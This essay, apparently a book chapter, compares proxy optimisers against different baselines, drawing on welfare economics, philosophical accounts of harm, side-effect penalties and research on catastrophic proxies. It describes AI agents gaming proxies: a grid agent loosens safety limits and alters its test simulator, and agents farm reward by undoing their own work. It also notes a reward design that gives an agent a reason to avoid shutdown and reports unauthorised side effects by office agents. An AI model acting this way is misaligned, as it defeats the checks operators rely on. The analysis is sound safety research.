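Neth's ideal proxy loss is a comparison with the best feasible state, where a state is feasible if there are enough resources for it, even if nobody knows how to reach it. The economist Harold Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, thought that comparisons like this misled economists. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he uses the term "nirvana approach" for comparing an ideal norm with an existing, imperfect institution. The alternative is to compare real institutions with each other. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was criticising Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets invest too little in research.

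Demsetz thought the nirvana approach was especially prone to three fallacies, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) lists as "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch" and "the people could be different". Someone who wants to replace the waiting-time target with doctors' judgement could commit all three by assuming that judgement must work well because the target works badly, that nobody has to spend time supervising doctors, and that doctors would never favour the patients who complain loudest.

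This is easy to do without noticing. Demsetz had done it two years earlier, according to *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (Cole, 2013), in a well-known article on property rights that claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one.

### Why a step towards the ideal can make things worse

Knowing the ideal often doesn't tell us which changes would be improvements. An ideally efficient economy satisfies a set of conditions, one of which is that no firm charges more than it costs to produce one more unit. A monopolist violates this condition, as the encyclopedia article *Theory of Second Best* explains. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition cannot hold, satisfying the others is, in general, no longer best. If an economy violates two or more conditions, removing one violation might not help, and *Welfare Economics and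 Second-Best Theory* adds that introducing another could even be an improvement.

Suppose a factory is the only seller of a chemical, and its production pollutes a river. If the factory sells Q tonnes, the price is 12 − Q per tonne. Each tonne costs 2 to make and does damage worth 4, which the factory doesn't pay for. The total benefit to society is what the chemical is worth to its buyers minus production costs and damage, which equals 6Q − Q²/2.

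The factory makes the most profit by selling 5 tonnes. Competing firms would keep producing until the price fell to 2, selling 10 tonnes. A tax of 4 per tonne would make producers pay for the damage.

| Policy | Tonnes sold | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the monopoly and the pollution alone | 5 | 17.5 |
| Break up the monopoly only | 10 | 10 |
| Tax the pollution only | 3 | 13.5 |
| Do both | 6 | 18 |

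The monopoly sells too little, and untaxed pollution makes it profitable to sell too much, so each flaw partly offsets the other. Fixing only one makes the outcome worse, although fixing both is best.

Something similar can happen with proxies. In the happiness and beauty example from the previous section, a robot with the wrong target might also run out of power when it reaches the peak. Starting from (3, 3), it would leave the world at 6.58. If an engineer fixed the power supply but not the target, the world would end up at 4.25. The repair would bring the robot closer to the ideal in one respect but make the outcome worse.

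Second-best theory shows that a list of the ways in which a proxy falls short of the ideal doesn't tell us whether removing one of them would help. This result holds even though the theory is hard to use for recommending particular policies. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the theory as an exercise in filling imaginary boxes, and the example shows why one might think so, since its lesson depends on numbers that a real regulator would struggle to find. If each tonne did less than 2.5 of damage, breaking up the monopoly would be an improvement on its own. More distortions make the analysis harder still. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation*, model environmental policy in an economy with a labour tax and a monopoly, and find that monopoly power has two offsetting effects on welfare.

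### Comparing whole arrangements

If we can't judge flaws one at a time, we have to compare whole arrangements. Ronald Coase recommended this in a 1960 article about pollution and other harmful side effects. Most economists of the time thought governments had to restrain the people who caused them, usually with a tax. Oliver Williamson retells Coase's argument in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). If bargaining cost nothing, a factory and the people downstream would negotiate an efficient result whoever had the legal right to the river, and a tax would have nothing to correct. Bargaining does cost something, but so do taxes and regulators. Coase concluded that we should study a world with these costs and compare what each arrangement achieves overall.

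Williamson complains that policy analysts counted the costs of making deals in private markets, and called the result market failure, but assumed that governments had no such costs. People who compare proxies with human judgement can make the same mistake in either direction. They might count every way in which staff game a waiting-time target but ignore the favouritism that can occur when staff use their own judgement, or do the reverse.

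Williamson's remediableness criterion is meant to treat both sides alike. We should presume that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it into practice with an expected net gain. "Feasible" is more demanding here than in Neth's model. It rules out anything that works only if people have unlimited knowledge or never act in their own interest. The costs of switching also count, so an alternative that would be better if both arrangements started from scratch might still not be worth adopting.

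This criterion favours whatever arrangement already exists. In the hospital, checking cases would improve care by 3 points. If the burden of setting up the checks would outweigh all their future benefits, we should presume under the criterion that using the target alone is efficient. But in a second hospital that already has the checks, nobody would gain by dropping them, so we should presume that they are efficient too. The two hospitals might differ only because of who was in charge ten years ago. An arrangement can also meet the criterion because nobody has looked for a better one.

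Williamson replies that one can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to a better alternative are "unfair". Political obstacles with discriminatory origins don't count in an arrangement's favour, nor does a company's predatory behaviour to keep rivals out. But money that the existing firm has already sunk into its equipment may be a legitimate reason to delay a change. Williamson adds that unfair obstacles can persist even after they are exposed, but that movements such as the civil rights movement have overturned some.

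This deals with some of the worst cases. If a software company keeps its ranking system by refusing to let customers move their data, the system's survival isn't evidence that it is efficient. But it doesn't help with accidents of history, and Williamson doesn't want it to. In an overview for students, also called *Transaction cost economics* (2009), Williamson says that until someone demonstrates a better alternative, social scientists need to come to terms with such outcomes rather than denounce them. I think this is right about what to do next, since switching has real costs. It is wrong as a judgement of the original decision, or as advice to a third hospital that has neither the target nor the checks.

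Some economists accept that every institution we observe is efficient, a conclusion that critics find absurd. Leeson argues in *Logic is a Harsh Mistress* that this follows if people maximise, as economists generally assume, and that it doesn't prevent anyone from improving the world. If so, every proxy that anyone uses would also be efficient, so the term is not much use for judging proxies.

### Which alternatives are really available?

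The criterion also rules out some alternatives that only look feasible. In one of Williamson's examples, a large firm buys one of its suppliers. The firm could seemingly let the supplier carry on as before and intervene only when this would bring a net gain. It would then never do worse than two separate firms and would sometimes do better. Repeating this argument would imply that a single firm should run the whole economy.

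The argument fails because it depends on promises that nobody can enforce. The buyer promises to intervene only when it helps, but can misreport the circumstances to make an intervention look justified. The buyer also promises to let the supplier keep its earnings, but controls the accounts. The supplier promises to look after equipment that it no longer owns, and any neglect is discovered late and is hard to prove.

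People defend proxy optimisers with a similar argument, that you can't lose if you use the optimiser when it helps and ignore it otherwise. In the example with happiness and beauty, stopping the robot at the peak was the best option in the table for either start. That option exists only if someone can recognise the peak when the robot reaches it and has both the power and the motive to stop the robot. A hospital whose managers get a bonus for short waiting times may not be able to stop pursuing the target when it starts to damage care.

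Even after we decide what is feasible, we still have to choose a comparison. American antitrust courts face this choice when a company's conduct has both good and bad effects, for instance when two groups of doctors merge, improve their care and raise their prices. Hemphill (2016), in *Less Restrictive Alternatives*, describes two tools for such cases. A court can add up the benefits and harms to find the net effect, though courts seldom get that far. Or it can ask whether the company could have done something less restrictive instead, and if so, the company loses.

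The hospital's target would pass a test of net effect, since 60 is more than 55, but fail a test against the alternatives, since 63 was available. Whether to keep the target as it is depends on the second test, which includes the first because dropping the target is one of the alternatives.

### Worse off than before, or than otherwise

Comparisons with the past are common, probably because the figures are usually available, but they mislead when things would have changed anyway. A doctor who slows a fatal disease does not harm the patient, even though the patient ends up sicker than before treatment.

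*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. This avoids the problem because the baseline is what would have happened without the action, and the past is only evidence of that. Last year's score is good evidence if little else has changed, but poor evidence if the number of patients has doubled.

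The account has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause produces a bad outcome before another can. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. There are two camps close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill all of the refugees. The drone bombs the wrong camp and kills the refugees. Since they would have died anyway, they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the account implies that the drone didn't harm them, although most people would say that it did.

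I think pre-emption is a bigger problem for assigning blame than for making decisions. Suppose the government would have imposed the waiting-time target if the hospital's managers had not. The managers may still be responsible for its effects, but patients would have gained nothing if the managers had refused. So people can harm someone by adopting a proxy even if avoiding it would not have helped.

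People can also lower the baseline by having worse plans. In an example from the philosophers Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg, which Beckers and colleagues discuss, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both. Batman is therefore better off than he would otherwise have been, although the Joker could have left him alone. By the same reasoning, a company could defend a harmful ranking system by saying it had been about to release a worse one. When deciding what a company should do, what it could have done matters more than what it would have done.

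Omissions are also a problem for the account. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if Batman had given them to him, but Batman has only failed to benefit him. Similarly, if a hospital decides not to adopt a target that would have helped its patients a little, it would be odd to say that the hospital harmed them, unless it owed them that improvement.

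### Harm without a comparison

Because of such problems, some philosophers prefer accounts that don't compare outcomes. Elizabeth Harman, whom Richens and colleagues quote, says that you harm someone if you cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Her account correctly counts the drone as harmful, because it caused deaths, and keeping the golf clubs as harmless, because that caused nothing on the list.

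Richens and colleagues object that we still need a comparison to establish causation. To say that an action caused a death, we normally have to think about what would have happened without it. They also point out that some harms don't leave people in a bad state. If a thief takes half of someone's lottery winnings, the thief has harmed them, but having half a jackpot is not bad in itself.

Another difficulty is that a proxy optimiser could harm people, on an account like Harman's, without that being a sufficient reason to turn it off. In an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks Betty's arm in the process. Shiffrin thinks Veronica harmed Betty, and on Harman's account she clearly did. But if breaking Betty's arm was the only way to save her, Veronica was right to do it.

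The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from the debate that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with more coherent concepts. That might be the best advice for philosophers, but people who build automated systems need a definition they can apply, because laws and safety rules already refer to harm. Beckers and colleagues count over 25 mentions of it in the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act.

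### Choosing a default

Richens and colleagues make the counterfactual account precise by asking the user to choose a default action. For each person, we take the utility they would have had under the default and subtract the utility they actually get. If the result is negative, it counts as zero. Expected harm is the average of these numbers:

expected harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))]

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies who would have survived under the default. The table shows expected harm for two defaults. The 0.16 figure is based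 on the assumption that a patient's reaction to one treatment is independent of their reaction to the other.

| Action | Survival rate | Expected harm if the default is no treatment | Expected harm if the default is treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Giving no treatment is harmless under the first default but is the most harmful option under the second, because half of the patients die without treatment and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of those who die. Richens and colleagues would use the first default for a bystander with no duty of care, and the second for a doctor who ignores guidelines that require treatment 1.

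A treatment can cause harm and still be much better than the default. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility minus the default's equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, so it saves 30 more patients in every hundred. If it were the only treatment available, it would be strange to refuse it because it causes harm. One could still refuse it by giving harm extra weight, which Richens and colleagues allow for by subtracting λ times the expected harm from expected utility. In this case, λ would have to be above 3 for no treatment to score higher.

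In practice, the more useful comparison may be with a slightly weaker version of the same policy. Richens and colleagues apply their measure of harm to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a statistical model of how symptoms respond to the dose. With no drug as the default, they find a dose that causes 90% less harm than the dose with the greatest average effect, but is only 2% less effective on average. They describe the extra harm from choosing a dose only for its average effect as an example of Goodhart's law. These figures rely on the model, because no trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Trial data can also hide large differences in harm, as with Treatments 1 and 2, which have identical survival rates even though only one of them kills people who would have lived.

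Beckers and colleagues choose a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below the default and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they ask what would have happened under the alternative, but they may hold some other facts fixed. In the drone example, they can hold fixed that the rebels never attacked. The refugees would then have lived if the drone had not bombed them, so the drone caused their deaths.

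The default also determines whether an act harms someone or only fails to benefit them. If Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, the default is to have none, and Batman does no harm by keeping them. A waiter who gets no tip is in the same causal situation as Robin. But most American waiters expect tips, so their default is higher, and a customer who doesn't tip harms them. In much of Europe, the same customer does no harm because waiters there don't count on tips.

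Whether an AI system has harmed someone can depend on what the outcome is compared with. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a system that reads brain scans is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what would probably have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes the policy could have produced. Both could be right, because the hospital might have chosen the best available policy and still have harmed this patient.

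Each group criticises the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, nobody who performs the default can do harm. If a doctor prescribes a drug according to the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the natural default is to follow the guidelines, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the default here should be no treatment, since we want to know what the drug did.

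They themselves object that Beckers and colleagues have too much freedom in choosing what to hold fixed. They imagine an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy sharpshooter then kills. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. Beckers and colleagues could hold fixed that the second sharpshooter didn't fire and conclude that the officer harmed the soldier, although no rescue could have succeeded.

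I find both criticisms fairly convincing, and they suggest that a formal definition can't replace a judgement about what people are entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can choose different defaults, and Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever asks the question. The definitions are useful because anyone who applies them has to state a default. But someone who wants to show that a proxy optimiser is harmful has to defend that default as well as do the calculation.

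### Outcomes that are unacceptable whatever the alternative

Some people would say that we don't need to know what the alternative is when a system might cause the worst outcomes, such as destroying a community or killing thousands of people. Cross and colleagues' definition of a catastrophic proxy fits this view because it uses a fixed threshold.

If one option falls below a threshold and another doesn't, we can rule out the first without working out exactly how good either is. If every option falls below it, we can conclude that the options themselves are a problem. Suppose a regulator decides that no hospital should score below 65. Keeping the target gives 60, dropping it gives 55, and adding the checks gives 63. The regulator can conclude that the hospital needs more money, or that the government should have acted earlier.

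But the threshold doesn't help the hospital choose, because all three options are unacceptable and it has to pick one. If it avoids the target because 60 is unacceptable, patients get 55. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a disease for which surgery offers only temporary relief. A successful operation leaves the patient well below normal health, but it would be wrong to say the surgeon harmed them, because nobody could have done better.

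Risk raises the same problem for a threshold below which outcomes are unacceptable. Suppose a proxy optimiser has a 2% chance of ending below the threshold and the institution it would replace has a 3% chance. A rule against accepting any such chance excludes both, so to choose between them we have to compare the optimiser's risk with the institution's.

One could instead hold that certain acts, such as deceiving patients or killing innocent people, are wrong whatever the alternative. A rule like this doesn't need a baseline, and it can justify refusing to do them even if things turn out worse. It would forbid a hospital from falsifying records to meet its target, but it would rule out optimising a proxy in general only if one could show that the optimisation requires such acts.

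### What each comparison can justify

For each comparator, the table gives the meaning of "harmful", what one has to show to establish harm, and whether that harm implies that one should avoid the proxy optimiser. It assumes that the aim is to maximise true utility, apart from any rules about forbidden acts.

| Comparator | What "harmful" then means | Premise needed | Does "avoid it" follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
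| The ideal | The result is worse than the best that resources would allow | The best states keep something that the proxy sacrifices | No, unless someone can reach the ideal at an acceptable cost |
| The past starting state | Things are worse than they were | True utility fell between the start and the end | Only if avoiding the optimiser would preserve the starting state, or something better than the optimiser's result |
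| What would otherwise have happened | Things are worse than they would have been | A forecast of the world without the optimiser | Yes, if the choice is between this optimiser and that world |
| The best feasible alternative, with its costs | Some available option would do better | A list of options that people can really carry out, with the costs of switching | Yes, though the better option may be to pursue the same proxy less hard |
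| A chosen default | Someone is worse off than the default would have left them, or below the level they could expect | A defence of the default and a causal model | Only if an available option is better once harms and benefits have their proper weight |
| No comparator (Harman's account) | The optimiser causes pain, disease, death or another bad state | Evidence that it causes the bad state | No, since the alternative may be worse |
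| A fixed threshold | The result is unacceptable | A reason for setting the threshold there | Only if another available option stays above the threshold |

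## Is doing nothing, or acting without a goal, a safe alternative?

The simplest default is to do nothing. A designer who doubts a system's goal could leave it switched off, or at least penalise it for side effects, which are changes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. Researchers who study side effects have tried to make this idea precise. A robot carrying a box across a room, for example, might cause a side effect by breaking a vase in its path, because nobody mentioned the vase in its objective.

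### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

reward for the task − β × distance from a baseline state

The number β sets how much changes count. The designer has to choose the baseline state, but doesn't have to list everything worth protecting.

One choice of baseline is the state of the world when the agent was switched on. This works if only the agent changes the world. But in one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the starting state can't be restored, and the agent is penalised for something it didn't do. With two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt.

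The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another case, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

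The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The agent is then penalised only once for each change, so it gains nothing by undoing its own work. Agents with this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe.

A penalty with a badly chosen baseline could be worse than no penalty. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, agents without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, while agents whose penalty led them to take the sushi or put the vase back scored 0. In another test, where the quickest route involved pushing a box irretrievably into a corner, the agent without a penalty scored 0 and agents with the better penalties scored close to 1.

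The stepwise baseline has its own flaw, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an open door. An agent has to go to a shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. To catch delayed effects like this, the agent predicts what would happen if it did nothing further, so it is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase anyway, so the agent has no reason to close it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), which Krakovna posted under the name Vika, gives a similar example of a car at a red light. The car is penalised for the predicted collision with a pedestrian when it accelerates, and then has no incentive to brake.

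| Baseline | Comparison state | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent was switched on | Prevent changes that other people or nature cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undo the benefits of its own task |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leave delayed harms to happen once they are under way |

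Krakovna and colleagues now recommend inaction from the start as the baseline, with a task reward that the agent keeps receiving as long as the vase is intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, partly because that baseline never penalises the agent for doing nothing.

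### When inaction does harm

None of this research shows that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues say explicitly that their baseline is what happens by default, which can be bad. They use the baseline to separate what the agent causes from what would have happened anyway, much as the counterfactual account of harm does.

Whether inaction is safe depends on what the system already controls. Lindner and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot can usually stop without hurting anyone, but a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Unsafe inaction also distorts a penalty that uses doing nothing as its baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car is on a winding road, where doing nothing always means a crash. The agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better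 baseline, but somebody would then have to specify what good driving is, and the penalty was supposed to avoid that kind of work.

Penalising all change also assumes that the world is already arranged to suit people. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that, while doing something else, discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air with no drawbacks. The penalty would discourage the agent from using it. They also describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Because mass is only a proxy for harm, the controller might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

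Recent work instead judges AI agents in offices by what the user has authorised. According to *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 frontier models caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of their runs across 201 tasks, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. An agent that did nothing would have caused none but left the work undone. To decide whether using such agents is better than doing nothing, an employer needs to know how much damage the side effects did and how much the work was worth.

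### Acting without a goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (March 2026) give the most developed argument that inaction is safer than pursuing a proxy. They define catastrophe relative to a baseline and model an agent that chooses a policy, which leads to an outcome with a true utility between −1 and 1. The agent maximises a proxy that was fixed before the agent learned about its environment.

One of the two reference points for the result is contemporary value, the expected true utility of the best policy that anyone could choose without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A neural network with random weights is a typical uninformed policy. If it controls a humanoid robot, the robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

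Primordial value is the expected true utility when a capable agent that knows its environment perfectly maximises the best uninformative goal. Such a goal is like a neural network with random weights. A superintelligent robot would do everything it could to reach states that the goal happens to rate highly, and those states might look nothing like the world we know. Marklund and colleagues therefore expect primordial value to be close to zero and far below contemporary value.

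A result is catastrophic if its expected true utility falls below a threshold, which can be anywhere from primordial value plus half a standard deviation up to contemporary value. So an agent can do worse than an uninformed policy without the result being catastrophic, if the threshold is low enough.

Their main example is an electricity company that considers using an AI coding agent to maintain the software for its grid. Contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps that value. Random actions would probably also do little damage, because getting a change to the software accepted takes some skill.

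Now suppose the agent is highly skilled, and its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both parts of the proxy look excellent, but the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid these tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

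### How much information a safe proxy needs

Their Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information about true utility that a proxy must contain for the result of maximising it to stay above the threshold. They explain the theorem with a toy case.

Suppose there are infinitely many outcomes, each either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). Each is safe with probability p, independently of the others. The outcomes are sorted at random into L equally likely groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer must write the proxy without knowing which group that will be. The agent then learns which group is attainable and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy value.

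If the proxy contains no information, the agent's pick is safe with probability p, so p is primordial value. An uninformed policy is safe with a higher probability, which the toy case simply assumes. To raise the agent's chance of a safe pick from p to some threshold t, the proxy has to contain information about outcomes in every group, since any of them might turn out to be the attainable one. Information about one group is no help with another. The total is therefore at least

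L × [t log₂(t/p) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − p))] bits.

The bracketed expression, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the least information needed to raise the chance of success from p to t within one group. In the general theorem, the multiplier L becomes 1 divided by the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the threshold is 50% and there are a million groups. Each group needs about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. If only one outcome in a billion is safe, the minimum rises to about 1.7 megabytes. Both amounts are small by the standards of AI training.

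Marklund and colleagues give a far larger figure for the grid, millions or billions of terabytes. They treat an outcome as a whole record of future data, prompts and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and reason that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case most were unattainable. But the bound depends on the information needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If 1% of outcomes are safe, fewer than 7 bits are enough to single one out, however long the records are. The figure reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. They might be, if most conceivable records are gibberish. But the theorem also assumes that attainable outcomes are no more likely to be good than unattainable ones, which is doubtful here because a real grid doesn't produce gibberish.

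The assumption that outcomes are good or bad independently of one another matters even more. If it were true, learning that one blackout is bad would give us no information about whether the next one is. People's preferences are much more regular, and training a system on examples would be pointless if they weren't. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known categories and all outcomes in a category are equally good. The multiplier then depends on the probability that a capable agent can reach at least one outcome in a given category.

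Their argument that the multiplier would still be huge assumes that the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable. But "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" is a very large category, and a capable operator can nearly always reach some part of it. If there is a category like this, the multiplier is close to 1 and the minimum could be only a few bits. The theorem therefore can't show that safe proxies are impractical unless preferences are much less regular than they seem. Real proxies can still be unsafe, because a proxy can contain far more bits than the minimum and still be wrong about what matters.

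### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues call their result about limited optimisation Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about true utility, however small, there is a proxy that contains no more than that amount and that, when optimised with some limited strength, gives an expected result better than contemporary value.

The agent starts by choosing at random among the uninformed policies that are tied for best. It then shifts towards those with higher proxy values, but is penalised for moving away from its original random choice. This is a form of staying near a base policy. The theorem requires that some of the tied policies sometimes turn out better than others, since otherwise choosing between them would gain nothing.

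The proof uses a very convenient proxy: true utility multiplied by a small positive number η, plus random noise. As the agent begins to optimise, true utility rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true utility among the tied policies. This happens because the true-utility term always favours better policies, while the noise is as likely to favour a bad policy as a good one and so cancels out on average at first.

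For example, suppose two policies are tied because one will be worth 0.8 and the other 0.4, and nobody knows which is which. Contemporary value is 0.6. The variance is 0.04, so if η is 0.01, true utility initially rises by 0.0004 per unit of optimisation strength. With noise of standard deviation 1, even an agent that always chose the policy with the higher proxy value would gain less than 0.001, so the improvement that the theorem guarantees can be too small to notice.

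The theorem also doesn't cover every proxy. If we replace η with −η, the proxy contains as much information as before, but true utility falls from the first step. Real proxies can have this kind of error. If the grid's software has fewer shutdowns mainly when its safety limits are too loose, even a gentle push towards fewer shutdowns makes the grid more dangerous. A company that wants to rely on Goldilocks' Law therefore needs separate evidence that optimising its own proxy would at first raise true utility.

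The theorem by itself also doesn't describe a rise in true utility followed by a catastrophe. However strongly the agent optimises, the penalty restricts it to policies that were tied for best at the start. It becomes an unrestricted maximiser only if all policies were tied, which is roughly the situation Marklund and colleagues consider. Finding where true utility peaks, and how far it then falls, requires measurement.

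### Who is running the grid?

The grid example doesn't quite fit the definition it illustrates, because an uninformed policy reflects no preferences or knowledge of the environment, while the people who run a grid have both. Marklund and colleagues can treat the two as equivalent because an idle agent leaves those people in charge, so contemporary value is whatever they achieve.

The engineers who would run the grid without the AI are likely to have targets of their own. Suppose a regulator fines the company for every power cut. Its engineers might loosen the safety limits too, though more slowly and with more argument. Doing nothing with the AI would then leave the grid to a weaker optimiser of much the same proxy. That may well be safer, since the engineers can't rewrite the simulator overnight and some of them will refuse to. But it would be safer because people are limited and have other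 motives, even though they are also pursuing a goal.

The equivalence does not hold at all if the agent is already in charge. If software balances supply and demand every second, replacing it with a neural network with random weights would in effect leave that balance uncontrolled. Contemporary value, as the March paper defines it, could then be very low, and there might be no room for a threshold between it and primordial value.

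In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead define the baseline as the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, explicitly including whatever people would go on doing. Anything below this baseline is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic, since even a robot that knocks over a vase falls below it.

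Orthogonal value is a reference point for measuring how bad a result is. It is the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as one in which the state of the world is random at every moment. It is used instead of the worst possible outcome, which only a malicious agent would aim for. For example, people who clear a rainforest do terrible harm to the animals in it, but less than they would if harming animals were their goal.

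How catastrophic a result is depends on where it falls between the baseline value and the orthogonal value. If the baseline is worth 70 and the orthogonal value is 10, an agent that leaves the world at 40 has removed half of the baseline's advantage over an arbitrary world. This comparison is clearer than the one in the March paper, and it applies to software that is already in charge, as long as someone can say what would replace it. But the scale gives odd results when the baseline is poor. If the baseline is worth only 15, an agent that leaves the world at 12 has removed 60% of the advantage, although people have lost only 3 points.

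### A status quo that is getting worse

Marklund and colleagues describe contemporary value as the designer's starting point. But both papers count what happens after the decision, so the baseline is lower if the world is getting worse.

Suppose a grid's equipment is wearing out. Without the agent, the chance of a catastrophic blackout is 1% this year and rises by one percentage point each year. With the agent, it is 3% every year.

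| Period | Chance of a blackout without the agent | Chance with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 3% |
| 5 years | 14% | 14% |
| 10 years | 43% | 26% |

The agent triples the risk in its first year, but over ten years doing nothing is much more dangerous. Being able to do nothing is therefore reassuring only if we know what would happen if we did. The company might do better than either option by waiting a few years for a safer agent, or by spending the money on new equipment.

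### Is pessimism about proxies a fact about our world?

If we know that maximising a proxy would be worse than some default, perhaps we could tell the agent, as Stuart Armstrong suggests in *All I know is Goodhart*. True utility U is the proxy V plus an error W. If the agent considers every possible error exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out on average, and it simply maximises V.

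Suppose a default policy scores 0 on both the proxy and true utility, while maximising the proxy scores 10 on the proxy. The true utility of maximising is equally likely to be 15 above or 15 below that score, so it is either 25 or −5. The average is 10, so the agent maximises the proxy. But if we tell the agent that maximising the proxy does worse than the default, it can rule out 25. That leaves −5, so it chooses the default.

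Armstrong's example is a nail factory whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. A powerful agent would make vast amounts of metal and hardly any nails. Before we warn it, the agent has to take seriously the mirror-image possibility that we want to maximise twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails. Nobody wants that, and the warning rules it out. The warning is also more informative for a more powerful agent, because a larger gain in the proxy requires a larger error to cancel it.

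But the agent learns about only one policy, as a commenter on the post points out. Suppose another policy scores 9 on the proxy, and its error is also +15 or −15, independently of the first policy's error. The agent still expects 9 from it, so it switches from one extreme policy to another. To avoid this, it would need to know how the errors in different policies are related, which it can't learn from a single warning.

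The warning also has to be true, and whether it is depends on the default. Another commenter argues that optimising a proxy tends to make things worse than they were only if they were already unusually good compared with what one would expect from the universe. Marklund and colleagues' November paper gives three reasons to think our world is unusually good in this sense. People have improved it in the past, they will probably go on improving it, and evolution has fitted human preferences to conditions on Earth, such as the presence of oxygen.

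A third commenter doubts that the starting point matters so much, because even if the world were bad, a powerful agent with the wrong goal would take the resources that people could have used to improve it. This is a good reason not to build the agent, but it changes the comparison from how things are to what people could otherwise have achieved.

The pessimists can be right about the most powerful optimisers even if the world isn't good in any ordinary sense. A badly run hospital is still much better for its patients than almost any other arrangement of the same atoms, so an agent that could rearrange everything could make things much worse for them. Managers given a waiting-time target don't have that power. At worst, they will probably run the hospital badly in a different way, and if it is already run badly enough, the target may improve it.

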